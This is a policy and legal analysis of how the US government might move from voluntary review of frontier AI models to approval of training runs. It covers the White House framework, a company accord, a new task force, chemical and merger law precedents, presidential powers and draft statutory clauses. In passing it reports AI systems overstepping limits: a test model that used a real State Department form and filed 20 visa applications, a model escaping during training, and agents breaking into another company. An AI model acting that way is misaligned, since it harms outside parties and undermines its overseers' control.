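The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which the White House kept private anyway. An official told Axios that material being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Outsiders therefore know about the framework mostly from unnamed people briefed on the meetings.

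Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Closed-source here means that the developer does not release the model's weights. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework also disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. A training rule could hardly keep this exception, because a developer can wait until training ends to decide whether to publish the weights, and until then officials have only its stated intention to go by.

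Even companies inside the process, which sent back edits on a draft, are now relying largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The framework reportedly has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the one at Hugging Face.

It is also unclear which companies take part. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reports that the NSA's deputy director did not name them. According to CNN's sources, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were due to attend the August meeting, though a company can attend without submitting a model. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the text.

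The clearest confirmed case is OpenAI's new Astra model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said in early September that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". CBS News noted that neither the company nor the government has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place. No public information shows whether the review changed Astra or its launch date.

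The best evidence of a changed release predates the framework. In June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, after showing officials what the model could do and telling them which partners were taking part. CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported that the request delayed the full public launch. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the restricted rollout at two weeks.

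Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, writes that officials had the power to approve partners, while OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman's complaint supports Washenko's account. He wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. OpenAI also said that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

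To review training plans as well, the administration would need far more staff than its civilian testing centre can afford. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 8 November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At $200,000 per person in salary and overheads, that would pay for 50 people. Initial reviews of 70 training applications a year would occupy about 46 of them, leaving about four for checkpoint reviews, inspections and tests of finished models.

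### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The autumn brought a company pledge, a task force and deadlines, but no binding rule. When six companies signed the voluntary accord on 29 September, the White House was considering whether to make it binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the accord. By the end of the month, the companies would set out how they will monitor their models and keep them from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance, CNA reported. Microsoft, which had reviewed the framework in August, did not attend as a signatory.

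A signatory does not break any law by missing these dates. If it falsely told customers that it had hired an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the statement as deceptive. An FTC action would penalize the false claim but would not give any official the power to delay a training run.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, but the starting date is uncertain. Counting from the announcement puts the deadline at 1 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February.

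In the Force's first case, Anthropic was testing a model by having it fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself reported the episode.

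The Force's leaders responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The warning appears to have no basis in any statute or rule. At its first meeting, the Force put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

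On 17 October, Clayton said the public wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". He cited the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). He also said he did not want to hold developers back. The Force does not appear to have published any interim recommendations by 4 December.

Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, including those during training. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to advise on legislation and regulation, but its founding memorandum limits the advice to proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence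 Task Force* (2026).

A mandatory reporting rule could help bring about an approval requirement, or it could become a substitute for one. Officials would learn how often things go wrong during training, and a run of bad reports would give Congress a reason to intervene earlier in the process. But an administration could also cite the new reporting law to reassure worried voters, then wait years to see whether it works. Given Clayton's remarks and the Justice Department's instructions, reporting looks more likely to become a substitute for approval under this president.

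### The five changes

The order's early-access window would need five changes to become a requirement for federal approval before training. The president and the agencies could make some of these changes within the voluntary scheme, but none would bind a developer without a statute.

| Change | Who could make it | Legal authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part becomes compulsory | Congress, or the president if an existing law allows it | A statute that lets the government compel companies; an order alone directs only agencies |
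| Notice moves from release to the start of training | The agencies could invite early notices now; Congress could require them | None for an invitation; a statute for a duty |
| FLOP replaces the cyber benchmark as the trigger | The president for the voluntary scheme; Congress for a legal duty | An amended order, or a statute that sets the number or tells an agency to set it |
| Officials can hold a run | Congress, or possibly the president in an emergency | A statute that gives the power; a new one should also set the grounds, the time limit and the route of appeal |
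| Violations carry penalties | Congress | A statute; an agency cannot invent a fine, though it can use one from a law it already enforces |

Some of these changes depend on others. If notice moves to the start of training, the classified cyber benchmark can't be the trigger, because there is no model to test yet. Officials would have to use a FLOP count or the test results of the developer's previous model instead. Penalties serve no purpose until there is a legal duty that someone could breach.

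The Congressional Research Service's analysis of the order warns that a voluntary scheme may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks. A prominent refusal would strengthen the case for making participation mandatory, and a dangerous model that fell outside the NSA's criteria would strengthen the case for broadening them. If testers ran out of time and the model then did damage, Congress would probably be asked for a hold on release. But all three events would concern a finished model, so they support release approval at least as much as training approval. An escape during training, like the one at OpenAI in September, would be a stronger reason to move the review to before training.

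President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had already combined several of these features. It used an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to make companies report planned training runs above a FLOP threshold, but it gave officials no power to stop a run. Even fully restoring Biden's policy would therefore require companies only to notify the government, not to get its approval. The power to hold a run is the hardest of the five changes to obtain because it lets the government delay a company that has not yet done anything wrong.

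De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposes rules for the present framework that would also suit a binding one. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model by default. Officials would choose from a short, fixed list of outcomes, each with written reasons and a right of appeal. To restrict a model for longer, they would have to cite a specific legal power. If her default were applied to training, it would produce a notice-and-wait rule. She also argues that a developer should be able to predict before a run ends whether the government will review the model. She compares this with encryption exports, where officials published the key lengths that triggered controls but kept their assessment methods secret.

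### Pressure without a legal duty

Companies may cooperate with the voluntary framework because they fear the consequences of refusing. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The Mondaq analysis warns developers that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation.

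The government can apply this pressure in several ways. It is a large customer, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. It can also stop buying from a developer. The Pentagon named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards, and CNN reported that neither the military nor organisations working with it could then use the company's products. Officials also help decide which organisations get early access to a new model. De Mooy counts about 100 such organisations and finds no published criteria for choosing them. Developers have also known since June that the government can send them an export letter with little warning.

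This pressure differs from a legal requirement in what happens to a developer that refuses. Under a requirement, the developer faces a penalty set out in advance and can ask a court to overturn the decision. A developer that resists informal pressure may lose a contract or find its customers left off a list, without receiving a decision it could appeal. The pressure may be just as effective, especially on a company about to go public, but a laboratory with no government customers and no plan to offer its model abroad has much less to lose.

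It also works less well on training than on release. A launch is public, and a company wants it to go smoothly, so officials can ask for a delay. They cannot ask a company to postpone a training run they do not know about. Officials would most likely learn about a run from the developer. Axios reported in August that companies wanted to know early whether models still in development would fall under the framework. If those conversations became routine, officials might begin to comment on training plans, and a company might adjust a run to avoid trouble later. This would give officials influence over training, but it would meet none of the five conditions for an approval requirement.

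It is hard to judge whether informal review makes a law more likely. Companies that already submit their models have a reason to want their rivals bound by the same rules. In August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for Congress to set national standards and for a framework with defined criteria and timelines. But officials who can already delay a release with a phone call gain little from a statute that would give the developer deadlines and a right of appeal. The current arrangement suits the administration fairly well, which is a reason to doubt that the administration will ask Congress to replace it.

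### Does notice tend to become approval?

Opponents of even a mild notice rule argue that it would be the first step towards licensing. Drug law is one example, since the notice system created for drug sales in 1938 became full approval in 1962. Two other American laws, which President Ford signed less than two weeks apart in the autumn of 1976, are a closer test of the argument. Both made companies notify the government and wait, but only one later changed into something like approval.

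#### New chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the period by up to 90 days for good cause. If the agency did nothing, the company could start production.

The EPA had limited power to demand data or restrict a chemical during that time. A company had to submit the safety data it had, but the law did not require it to run a standard set of tests first. If the EPA thought the data were inadequate, it could propose an order restricting the chemical until better data arrived. If the company formally objected, the order did not take effect, and the agency generally had to ask a federal court for an injunction. A chemical could therefore pass review either because the EPA had found it safe or because the agency knew very little about it.

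The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act reversed the default in June 2016. The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical. The company may begin if the agency finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If the information is insufficient, the EPA must issue an order that restricts the chemical or bars it until the company supplies more. If the 90 days expire without a finding, the company still cannot begin, though the agency must refund its fee.

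#### Mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and usually to wait 30 days before closing. If the deal worries the agencies, they can issue a "second request" for documents and data. This extends the wait, normally until 30 days after both companies have substantially complied, and complying often takes months.

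When the waiting period ends, the companies may complete the deal unless a court stops them. An agency that objects has to argue in court that the merger would probably harm competition. Companies that close a deal without filing face civil penalties of more than $50,000 a day. Congress has amended the law several times. In 2000 it raised the filing threshold and added 10 days to the 20-day wait that begins once companies comply with a second request. Congress has never required the agencies to approve a merger before it can proceed.

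#### Why the two laws diverged

The second request probably explains much of the difference. It lets merger officials get more information while the deal waits, so they usually know what they are allowing when they let a deal through. The EPA's silence meant much less, and critics could fairly say that the government had let chemicals onto the market without checking them.

The two reviews also rest on different kinds of law. Courts had spent decades before 1976 deciding whether mergers harm competition, and Congress added a waiting period to a system in which judges already made the final decision. New chemicals had no such body of case law, and they raised scientific questions that Congress was more willing to leave to an agency. Merger harms can also be partly reversed, since a court can order a merged company to sell a division, though this seldom undoes the harm fully, while no one can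 take a persistent chemical back out of a river.

Politics mattered at least as much as design. By 2016, states had begun to restrict chemicals on their own. The chemical industry wanted one national system, so it supported a stronger federal law that limited what states could do, and the House passed it 403 to 12. Merging companies had no comparable reason to accept federal approval.

An AI training notice would resemble the chemicals law in ways that favour approval: the developer would file before good evidence existed, an escaped model or stolen weights might be impossible to recover, and companies already want federal law to override the states. It would resemble merger review in having a few rich, well-advised applicants with plenty of internal documents to hand over. But if drafters copied the merger law's reliance on courts, judges would have no settled case law for deciding that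 a planned AI run is too dangerous.

A drafter who wants notice-and-wait to last should copy the second request. If officials can extend the wait until the developer answers specific questions, they have less need for a rule that blocks every run by default. Each extra month that the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example sits idle costs $144 million, so the law would need to limit the number of requests and set a deadline for the agency to read the answers.

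Neither example supports a forecast of rapid change. The move from notice to approval took 24 years for drug sales and 40 for new chemicals, and in both cases Congress had to pass another law. Notice was compulsory from the start in both cases, but Executive Order 14409 had not yet made it compulsory by early December 2026, six months after the order was issued.

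## What a president could order without Congress

A president could sign an order forbidding any developer to start a training run above 10^26 FLOP without the Commerce Department's consent. Whether developers would have to obey depends on a rule the Supreme Court set in 1952 and on how much power a few older statutes give the president.

### The steel mills case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would leave the army short of weapons, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to seize the mills. Justice Black wrote for the majority that such an order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution itself. No statute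 authorised the seizure, and the majority did not accept that the president's command of the armed forces let him take over private factories at home.

Judges now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which measures the president's power by what Congress has done. That power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when the president acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered a seizure power in 1947 and left it out of the labour law it passed that year. Congress has not voted down an approval requirement for AI training, so a president acting without a statute would probably fall into the uncertain category. But he would be stopping companies from doing something lawful on their own property, and *Youngstown* suggests that he would lose in court.

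The Defense Production Act of 1950 also gave Truman the option of requisitioning property, but government lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with powers over wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president today therefore has fewer powers under the Act than Truman did.

The most detailed survey of the remaining statutes is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, which Bullock and colleagues (2024) wrote a year and a half before the Supreme Court's tariff ruling. They asked whether the government could track and license frontier AI without new legislation. Their short answer was "no", but they thought several statutes could do part of the job, and put the Defense Production Act first. The Center for American Progress has also suggested applying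 that Act, federal contracts and emergency economic powers to AI.

### What the Defense Production Act can demand

Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary to administer the Act. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Commerce Department uses this power through BIS, which also runs export controls, mostly to survey industries that matter to defence. BIS last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

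President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Act much more ambitiously. It directed Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to disclose their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected both, and the results of red-team tests. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) predicted that the duty would cover companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Commerce said on social media in January 2024 that companies had begun to report, but it published no details.

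In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would have told BIS about any run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months, and about any very large computing cluster. The company would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. The developer in the earlier example, which planned to start on 1 June, would have listed its run in the notice due on 15 January. BIS would have known about the run more than four months before it began, but could not have stopped the company from starting on time.

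The reporting duty ended when Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and BIS never finished the regulation.

No court ruled on whether the reporting duty was lawful. The Washington Times (2024) reported that members of a House oversight committee disagreed about it. Some critics said that the Act exists to increase production, not restrict it. The Institute for Law & AI finds that argument legally dubious because section 705 concerns information and restricts nothing. It gives more weight to the fact that earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment, while Biden's order required reports indefinitely. It also notes that when President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he objected to using section 705 to collect such data from companies in peacetime.

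Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, are more sceptical. They call Title VII, the part of the Act that contains section 705, a "potpourri" of administrative provisions, and think it a poor basis for making a laboratory hand over a model for government vetting. Their objection applies more to vetting than to reporting. Disclosing the planned size and location of a run gives BIS the sort of facts it has always collected, but the Act has no provision for making a company give officials its product to test.

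Even on the broadest reading, section 705 would only let a president require companies to give notice of training runs. A president could tell companies to file a report 60 days before each run, so a company that changed its plans at the last minute would have to wait. But once the company had filed a truthful report and the 60 days had passed, officials could not use section 705 to delay the run further.

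#### Contracts and materials

Title I of the Act goes further because it lets the government interfere with what companies produce and for whom. The government can use the "priorities" power to make a company put a defence contract ahead of its other work, and the "allocations" power to direct how materials, services and facilities are distributed.

The priorities power could delay a training run without forbidding it. Suppose the Pentagon places a priority order for a month of computing on the 100,000 chips in the earlier example. The developer would have to do that work first. At the earlier rental price, the government would pay $144 million for each month of delay, and the developer could look for other chips in the meantime. The regulations also let a company reject a priority order for a service it does not perform, which might excuse a developer that never rents out its chips. If the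 Pentagon left the chips idle, a judge could reasonably doubt that it had needed them.

Allocations come closer to licensing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the government could use Title I to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or to order the rest to put other work ahead of dangerous models. The institute calls this approach "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. No president has used the allocations power since the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the priorities power instead to get masks and ventilators made.

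The statute also limits when the president can control the distribution of a material in the civilian market. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. Advanced AI chips might well qualify as scarce, but the finding has to be about supply, and keeping chips idle because the next model might be dangerous would not relieve a shortage.

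Congress may soon narrow Title I. H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would allow the government to use the priorities power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The bill as printed would also limit control over a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. A president could declare an AI emergency to meet the new condition, but any allocation order would then expire.

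#### Voluntary agreements

Section 708 protects competitors from antitrust suits when they carry out an agreement that the president has approved for national defence. Bullock and colleagues note that laboratories could use it to agree on a pause or on how fast their training runs should grow. President Trump used the provision in June 2026 to let munitions makers work together, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. Section 708 may be the most useful part of the Act for companies that want to slow down together but fear an antitrust case, though an agreement would not bind companies that stayed out.

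#### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act is temporary and, as of early December 2026, is due to expire within days. Congress let those provisions lapse in October and November 2025, then renewed them until 30 January 2026. A defence bill extended them to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 2004 of H.R. 6500 then changed that date to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). At the end of October, Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to need at least another temporary extension of the programmes that expire on 11 December.

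If Congress does not act, section 705 and Title I will lapse together. Section 708 would survive because it is permanent, as an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's paper (2025) notes. An order based on the lapsed provisions would lose its legal support until Congress revived the Act. After a lapse in October 1990, that took ten months. A president who wanted to use the Act to oversee training would have to ask Congress for an extension first, which would give its members a chance to forbid that use.

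### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 has the wording a training order would need, since it lets the president "prevent or prohibit" many kinds of transaction and the use of property, but it applies only when there is a foreign connection. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) sets out the requirements. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes mainly from outside the United States, and can then act only on property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest.

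An American company training on its own chips in Texas does not easily meet either condition. The government could call the threat foreign because Chinese spies might steal the weights. It could base the property interest on a foreign investor in the company or a foreign landlord of the data centre. But nearly every large American business has foreign shareholders, and if having them were enough, the president could regulate almost the whole economy under a statute that Congress limited to foreign property.

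In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court rejected a broad claim of presidential power under IEEPA. Trump had used the statute to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country, relying on his power to "regulate" importation. On 20 February 2026, six justices held that the word did not include a power to tax. A training ban would fit the text better than a tariff did, because the statute lists "prohibit" among the president's powers. The ruling alone therefore does not rule out such a ban, but the lack of a foreign interest probably would.

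IEEPA also does not let the president regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, an Anthropic customer that sued over the June export directive argued that AI models and their answers qualify too. The exception matters less for training, because a domestic run need not involve any imports or exports, but it could still protect a developer that buys foreign books or articles as training data.

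Two executive orders already apply these emergency powers to computing. Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in 2019, lets Commerce block dealings in communications technology supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control. Commerce could use it to stop an American laboratory from training on Chinese chips or in a Chinese company's cloud. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the order was designed for imports, so it gives Commerce no obvious power over an American developer using American equipment.

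Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to check the identities of foreigners who open accounts. Biden's 2023 order added a duty to report foreigners who rented computing to train large models with potential for cyberattacks. Commerce proposed rules for both in January 2024 but does not appear to have completed them. The rules would have informed officials about a foreign developer's training run on American servers, but would not have covered an American renting the same servers.

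Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president take control of some communications facilities in a war or other emergency, is an even less likely basis. Ball and Frazier dismiss both it and IEEPA as grounds for vetting American models, because courts would probably reject such broad readings of either law. Export-control law, which Commerce relied on in June, also depends on a transfer to a foreign person.

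### Conditions on federal contracts

The government has more freedom as a customer. The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 lets the president set policies that make federal purchasing economical and efficient, and presidents have long used it to attach conditions to contracts. A new order could tell agencies to buy AI only from developers that promise to get clearance from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre before any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The promise could cover every such run, including those for products the government never buys.

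A developer that signed the contract and then trained without clearance would be in breach. The agency could cancel the contract and might exclude the company from future ones. If the company had falsely certified compliance to get paid, the government could also seek triple damages under the False Claims Act. These consequences are serious for a company with large federal contracts, but a laboratory without federal customers could ignore the order.

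Courts have disagreed about how far such conditions can go. In 1979, the federal appeals court in Washington let President Carter require contractors to follow his limits on wage and price increases. In 2021, President Biden required contractors to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19. Three appeals courts ruled against him, partly because they found the link between vaccination and efficient purchasing too weak. A fourth sided with him, but its decision was no longer binding once the dispute became moot.

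A training condition would be easiest to defend for the model an agency is buying, since a buyer can reasonably care how securely its supplier made the product, and much harder to defend for a separate consumer model. An administration that wanted the condition to survive in court should probably limit it to models offered to the government, later versions of those models, and the facilities where the company trains them. That would still cover a lot, because the leading developers tend to sell the government the same models they sell everyone else.

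#### What happened when Anthropic refused

A firm that dislikes a proposed term can decline the contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether the government can punish a firm for doing so. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After the company missed a deadline to agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that nobody doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

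The Pentagon then sent Anthropic two letters, dated 3 March 2026, designating it a supply-chain risk. One relied on a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, and the other on a government-wide purchasing law, 41 U.S.C. 4713. Anthropic challenged the two designations separately, in a California district court and in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

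In California, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic on 26 March and temporarily blocked both the designation under the defence law and the directives from Hegseth and Trump. A&O Shearman reports that she found likely violations of due process and of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit a week after the ruling, according to Anthropic's own brief (2026).

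On 8 April, however, three judges on the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and scheduled argument for 19 May (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). But they were not persuaded that the government's action had discouraged Anthropic from speaking during the case, according to MeriTalk. Both rulings concerned temporary relief, so neither settles whether the designations were lawful.

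Judge Lin's ruling is still useful to a firm that might refuse a training condition. The defence law concerns adversaries who sabotage or secretly alter military systems, and a developer that openly declines to seek clearance for its runs doesn't fit that description well. The government could refuse to buy from the firm, but under her reasoning it would struggle to order other customers to stop doing business with it. The Washington ruling is less helpful to such a firm, because a designation that stays in force for months can do much of its damage before a court decides the case.

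### Would a training order survive in court?

Suppose that in February 2027 the president orders every developer to get the Commerce Department's approval before starting a training run above 10^26 FLOP. He declares an emergency, finds that advanced chips are scarce and critical, and cites Title I of the Defense Production Act. A developer sues over the order, which would meet all five conditions for a training approval requirement if the Act gave the president the power to issue it.

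Two recent lines of cases would shape the result. The major questions doctrine requires clear permission from Congress when the executive claims a power of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a broad reading of the government's power over power plant emissions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

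The government's best argument would start from the text of Title I, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities as he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The Act's definition of national defence, quoted by the Mercatus Center, includes homeland security and extends to critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI points out that official guidance says the Title I powers can be used to protect against cyberattacks. The danger is already real, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026. The government would argue that a data centre is a facility, and that an order deciding who may use it, and for what, allocates it. It would also cite *Loper Bright*, in which the Court accepted that Congress can expressly leave a judgment to the executive, as "deems necessary" seems to do.

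The developer would answer that the president's discretion applies only within the power Congress gave him. Allocating chips means sharing them out among competing uses, and an order that leaves them unused while officials read an application does not do that. The Act never mentions licensing research or computation. In more than seventy years, no president has used it to stop a company from making a new civilian product because the product might be dangerous. Congress is debating several bills to regulate frontier AI, which suggests that the president does not already have the power to license it. The developer could also quote section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed mandatory licensing, though that disclaimer does not bind a later order.

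*Learning Resources* strengthens the developer's case. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and treated the lack of any earlier tariff under IEEPA as a warning sign. Only those three relied on the doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. But the three dissenters, Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, had joined the majority in *West Virginia*. A developer might therefore find six justices willing to apply the doctrine to a domestic rule, and the other three might well conclude that "allocate" does not mean "license".

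The developer would probably win. The government would have a better chance if the order covered only one run during an actual attack, because judges are reluctant to overrule a president during an emergency and the claimed power would be much smaller. An order that only required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP would be even more likely to survive in court. It would rest on statutory language about collecting information, affect perhaps a few dozen companies, and extend a practice BIS has followed for decades. Challengers might also bring free-speech claims against any of these orders, as they could against an act of Congress.

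An order that courts eventually strike down can still control training for a long time. Lower courts ruled against Trump's tariffs in 2025 but paused their decisions during the appeals, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The broadest tariffs lasted more than ten months. Since a separate ruling in June 2025, a district judge who blocks a federal order can generally protect only the parties who sued. A developer that did not sue because it wanted to stay on good terms with the administration would remain bound while a rival's case went ahead. Many companies might apply for approval rather than leave their chips idle during the litigation.

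A forecaster has to decide in advance whether an order counts if developers obey it but a court later strikes it down. For a drafter, the safer course without Congress is to combine a reporting rule under section 705 with contract terms for companies that sell to the government. Officials would learn about most large runs and could object to some, but a developer with no federal contracts could report its run and start anyway.

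| Authority | What it can compel | Main legal weakness | How easily a successor could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's constitutional power alone | Probably nothing from a private developer in normal times | *Youngstown* | Immediately, by a new order |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Reports on planned runs, security and test results | Courts have not ruled on continuous reporting; the power expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it | An order at once; a finished regulation usually needs a new rulemaking, though officials could stop enforcing it |
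| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority for defence work; in theory, limits on who may use scarce chips | The text concerns supply and does not mention licensing; same expiry date | Immediately |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Nothing; it protects companies that agree to slow down together | Companies can stay out | The president could withdraw approval |
| IEEPA | A ban on dealings in property with a foreign interest | A domestic run may involve no foreign threat or property | Immediately, by ending the emergency |
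| Executive Order 13873 | An end to the use of technology from a foreign adversary's companies | It does not cover American equipment | The order at once; rules under it more slowly |
| Executive Order 13984 | Identity checks on foreign cloud customers, once Commerce completes the rules | It does not cover American customers | Immediately, while the rules remain unfinished |
| Contract conditions | Clearance for runs by companies that sell to the government | The link with efficient purchasing may be too weak | New contracts at once; existing ones by waiver or amendment |
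| Supply-chain designation | Exclusion of a company from some or all federal purchasing | The defence law concerns sabotage, and a California judge found likely violations of due process | The agency could withdraw it at any time |

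## What an act of Congress would have to say, and how it would fare in court

A president can probably make developers report large training runs, but Congress would almost certainly have to grant the power to stop one. An explicit grant would answer the major questions objection. Developers could still argue that the law restricts speech, hands legislative power to officials or denies them a fair procedure. No court appears to have ruled on an approval requirement for AI training, so lawyers have to reason from cases about films, encryption software, drugs and building permits.

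After the June export letter, Rozenshtein concluded that Congress would have to set standards and define a process if the federal government wanted to switch frontier models on and off. Days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments, with protection against political favouritism. A law requiring approval for training runs would need the same protection.

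### The clauses and the choice in each

| Clause | Main choice | A workable version |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developer | The company that directs the run, or the one that owns the chips | The company that directs it, with the affiliates it controls; cloud providers must check for clearance |
| Covered run | One compute threshold or two | Full review above a stated FLOP figure, and a short notice above a lower one |
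| Filing duty | Facts alone, or facts and predictions | Training plan, sites, security, containment, tests of earlier models and a forecast of abilities |
| Standard for approval | Proof of safety, or no unreasonable risk | Officials may object only to an unreasonable risk of serious harm outside the developer's systems, or to missing information |
| Default if the agency is silent | The run may proceed, or may not | It may proceed, unless the developer's previous model crossed a dangerous-capability threshold |
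| Time limits | Fixed or open-ended | 30 days, with one 15-day extension for written reasons |
| Holds and emergencies | Officials act alone, or need a judge | An immediate stop in an emergency; any hold longer than 60 days needs a court's agreement |
| Confidentiality | Silence for officials, or for the developer too | Criminal penalties for officials who leak; no gag on the developer |
| Penalties | A fixed sum, or a multiple of the run's cost | Up to three times the computing cost, which the government must seek in court |
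| Appeal | Any federal court, or one | The federal appeals court in Washington, with priority over other cases |
| Threshold updates | Congress or the agency | The agency, once a year, within limits that Congress sets |
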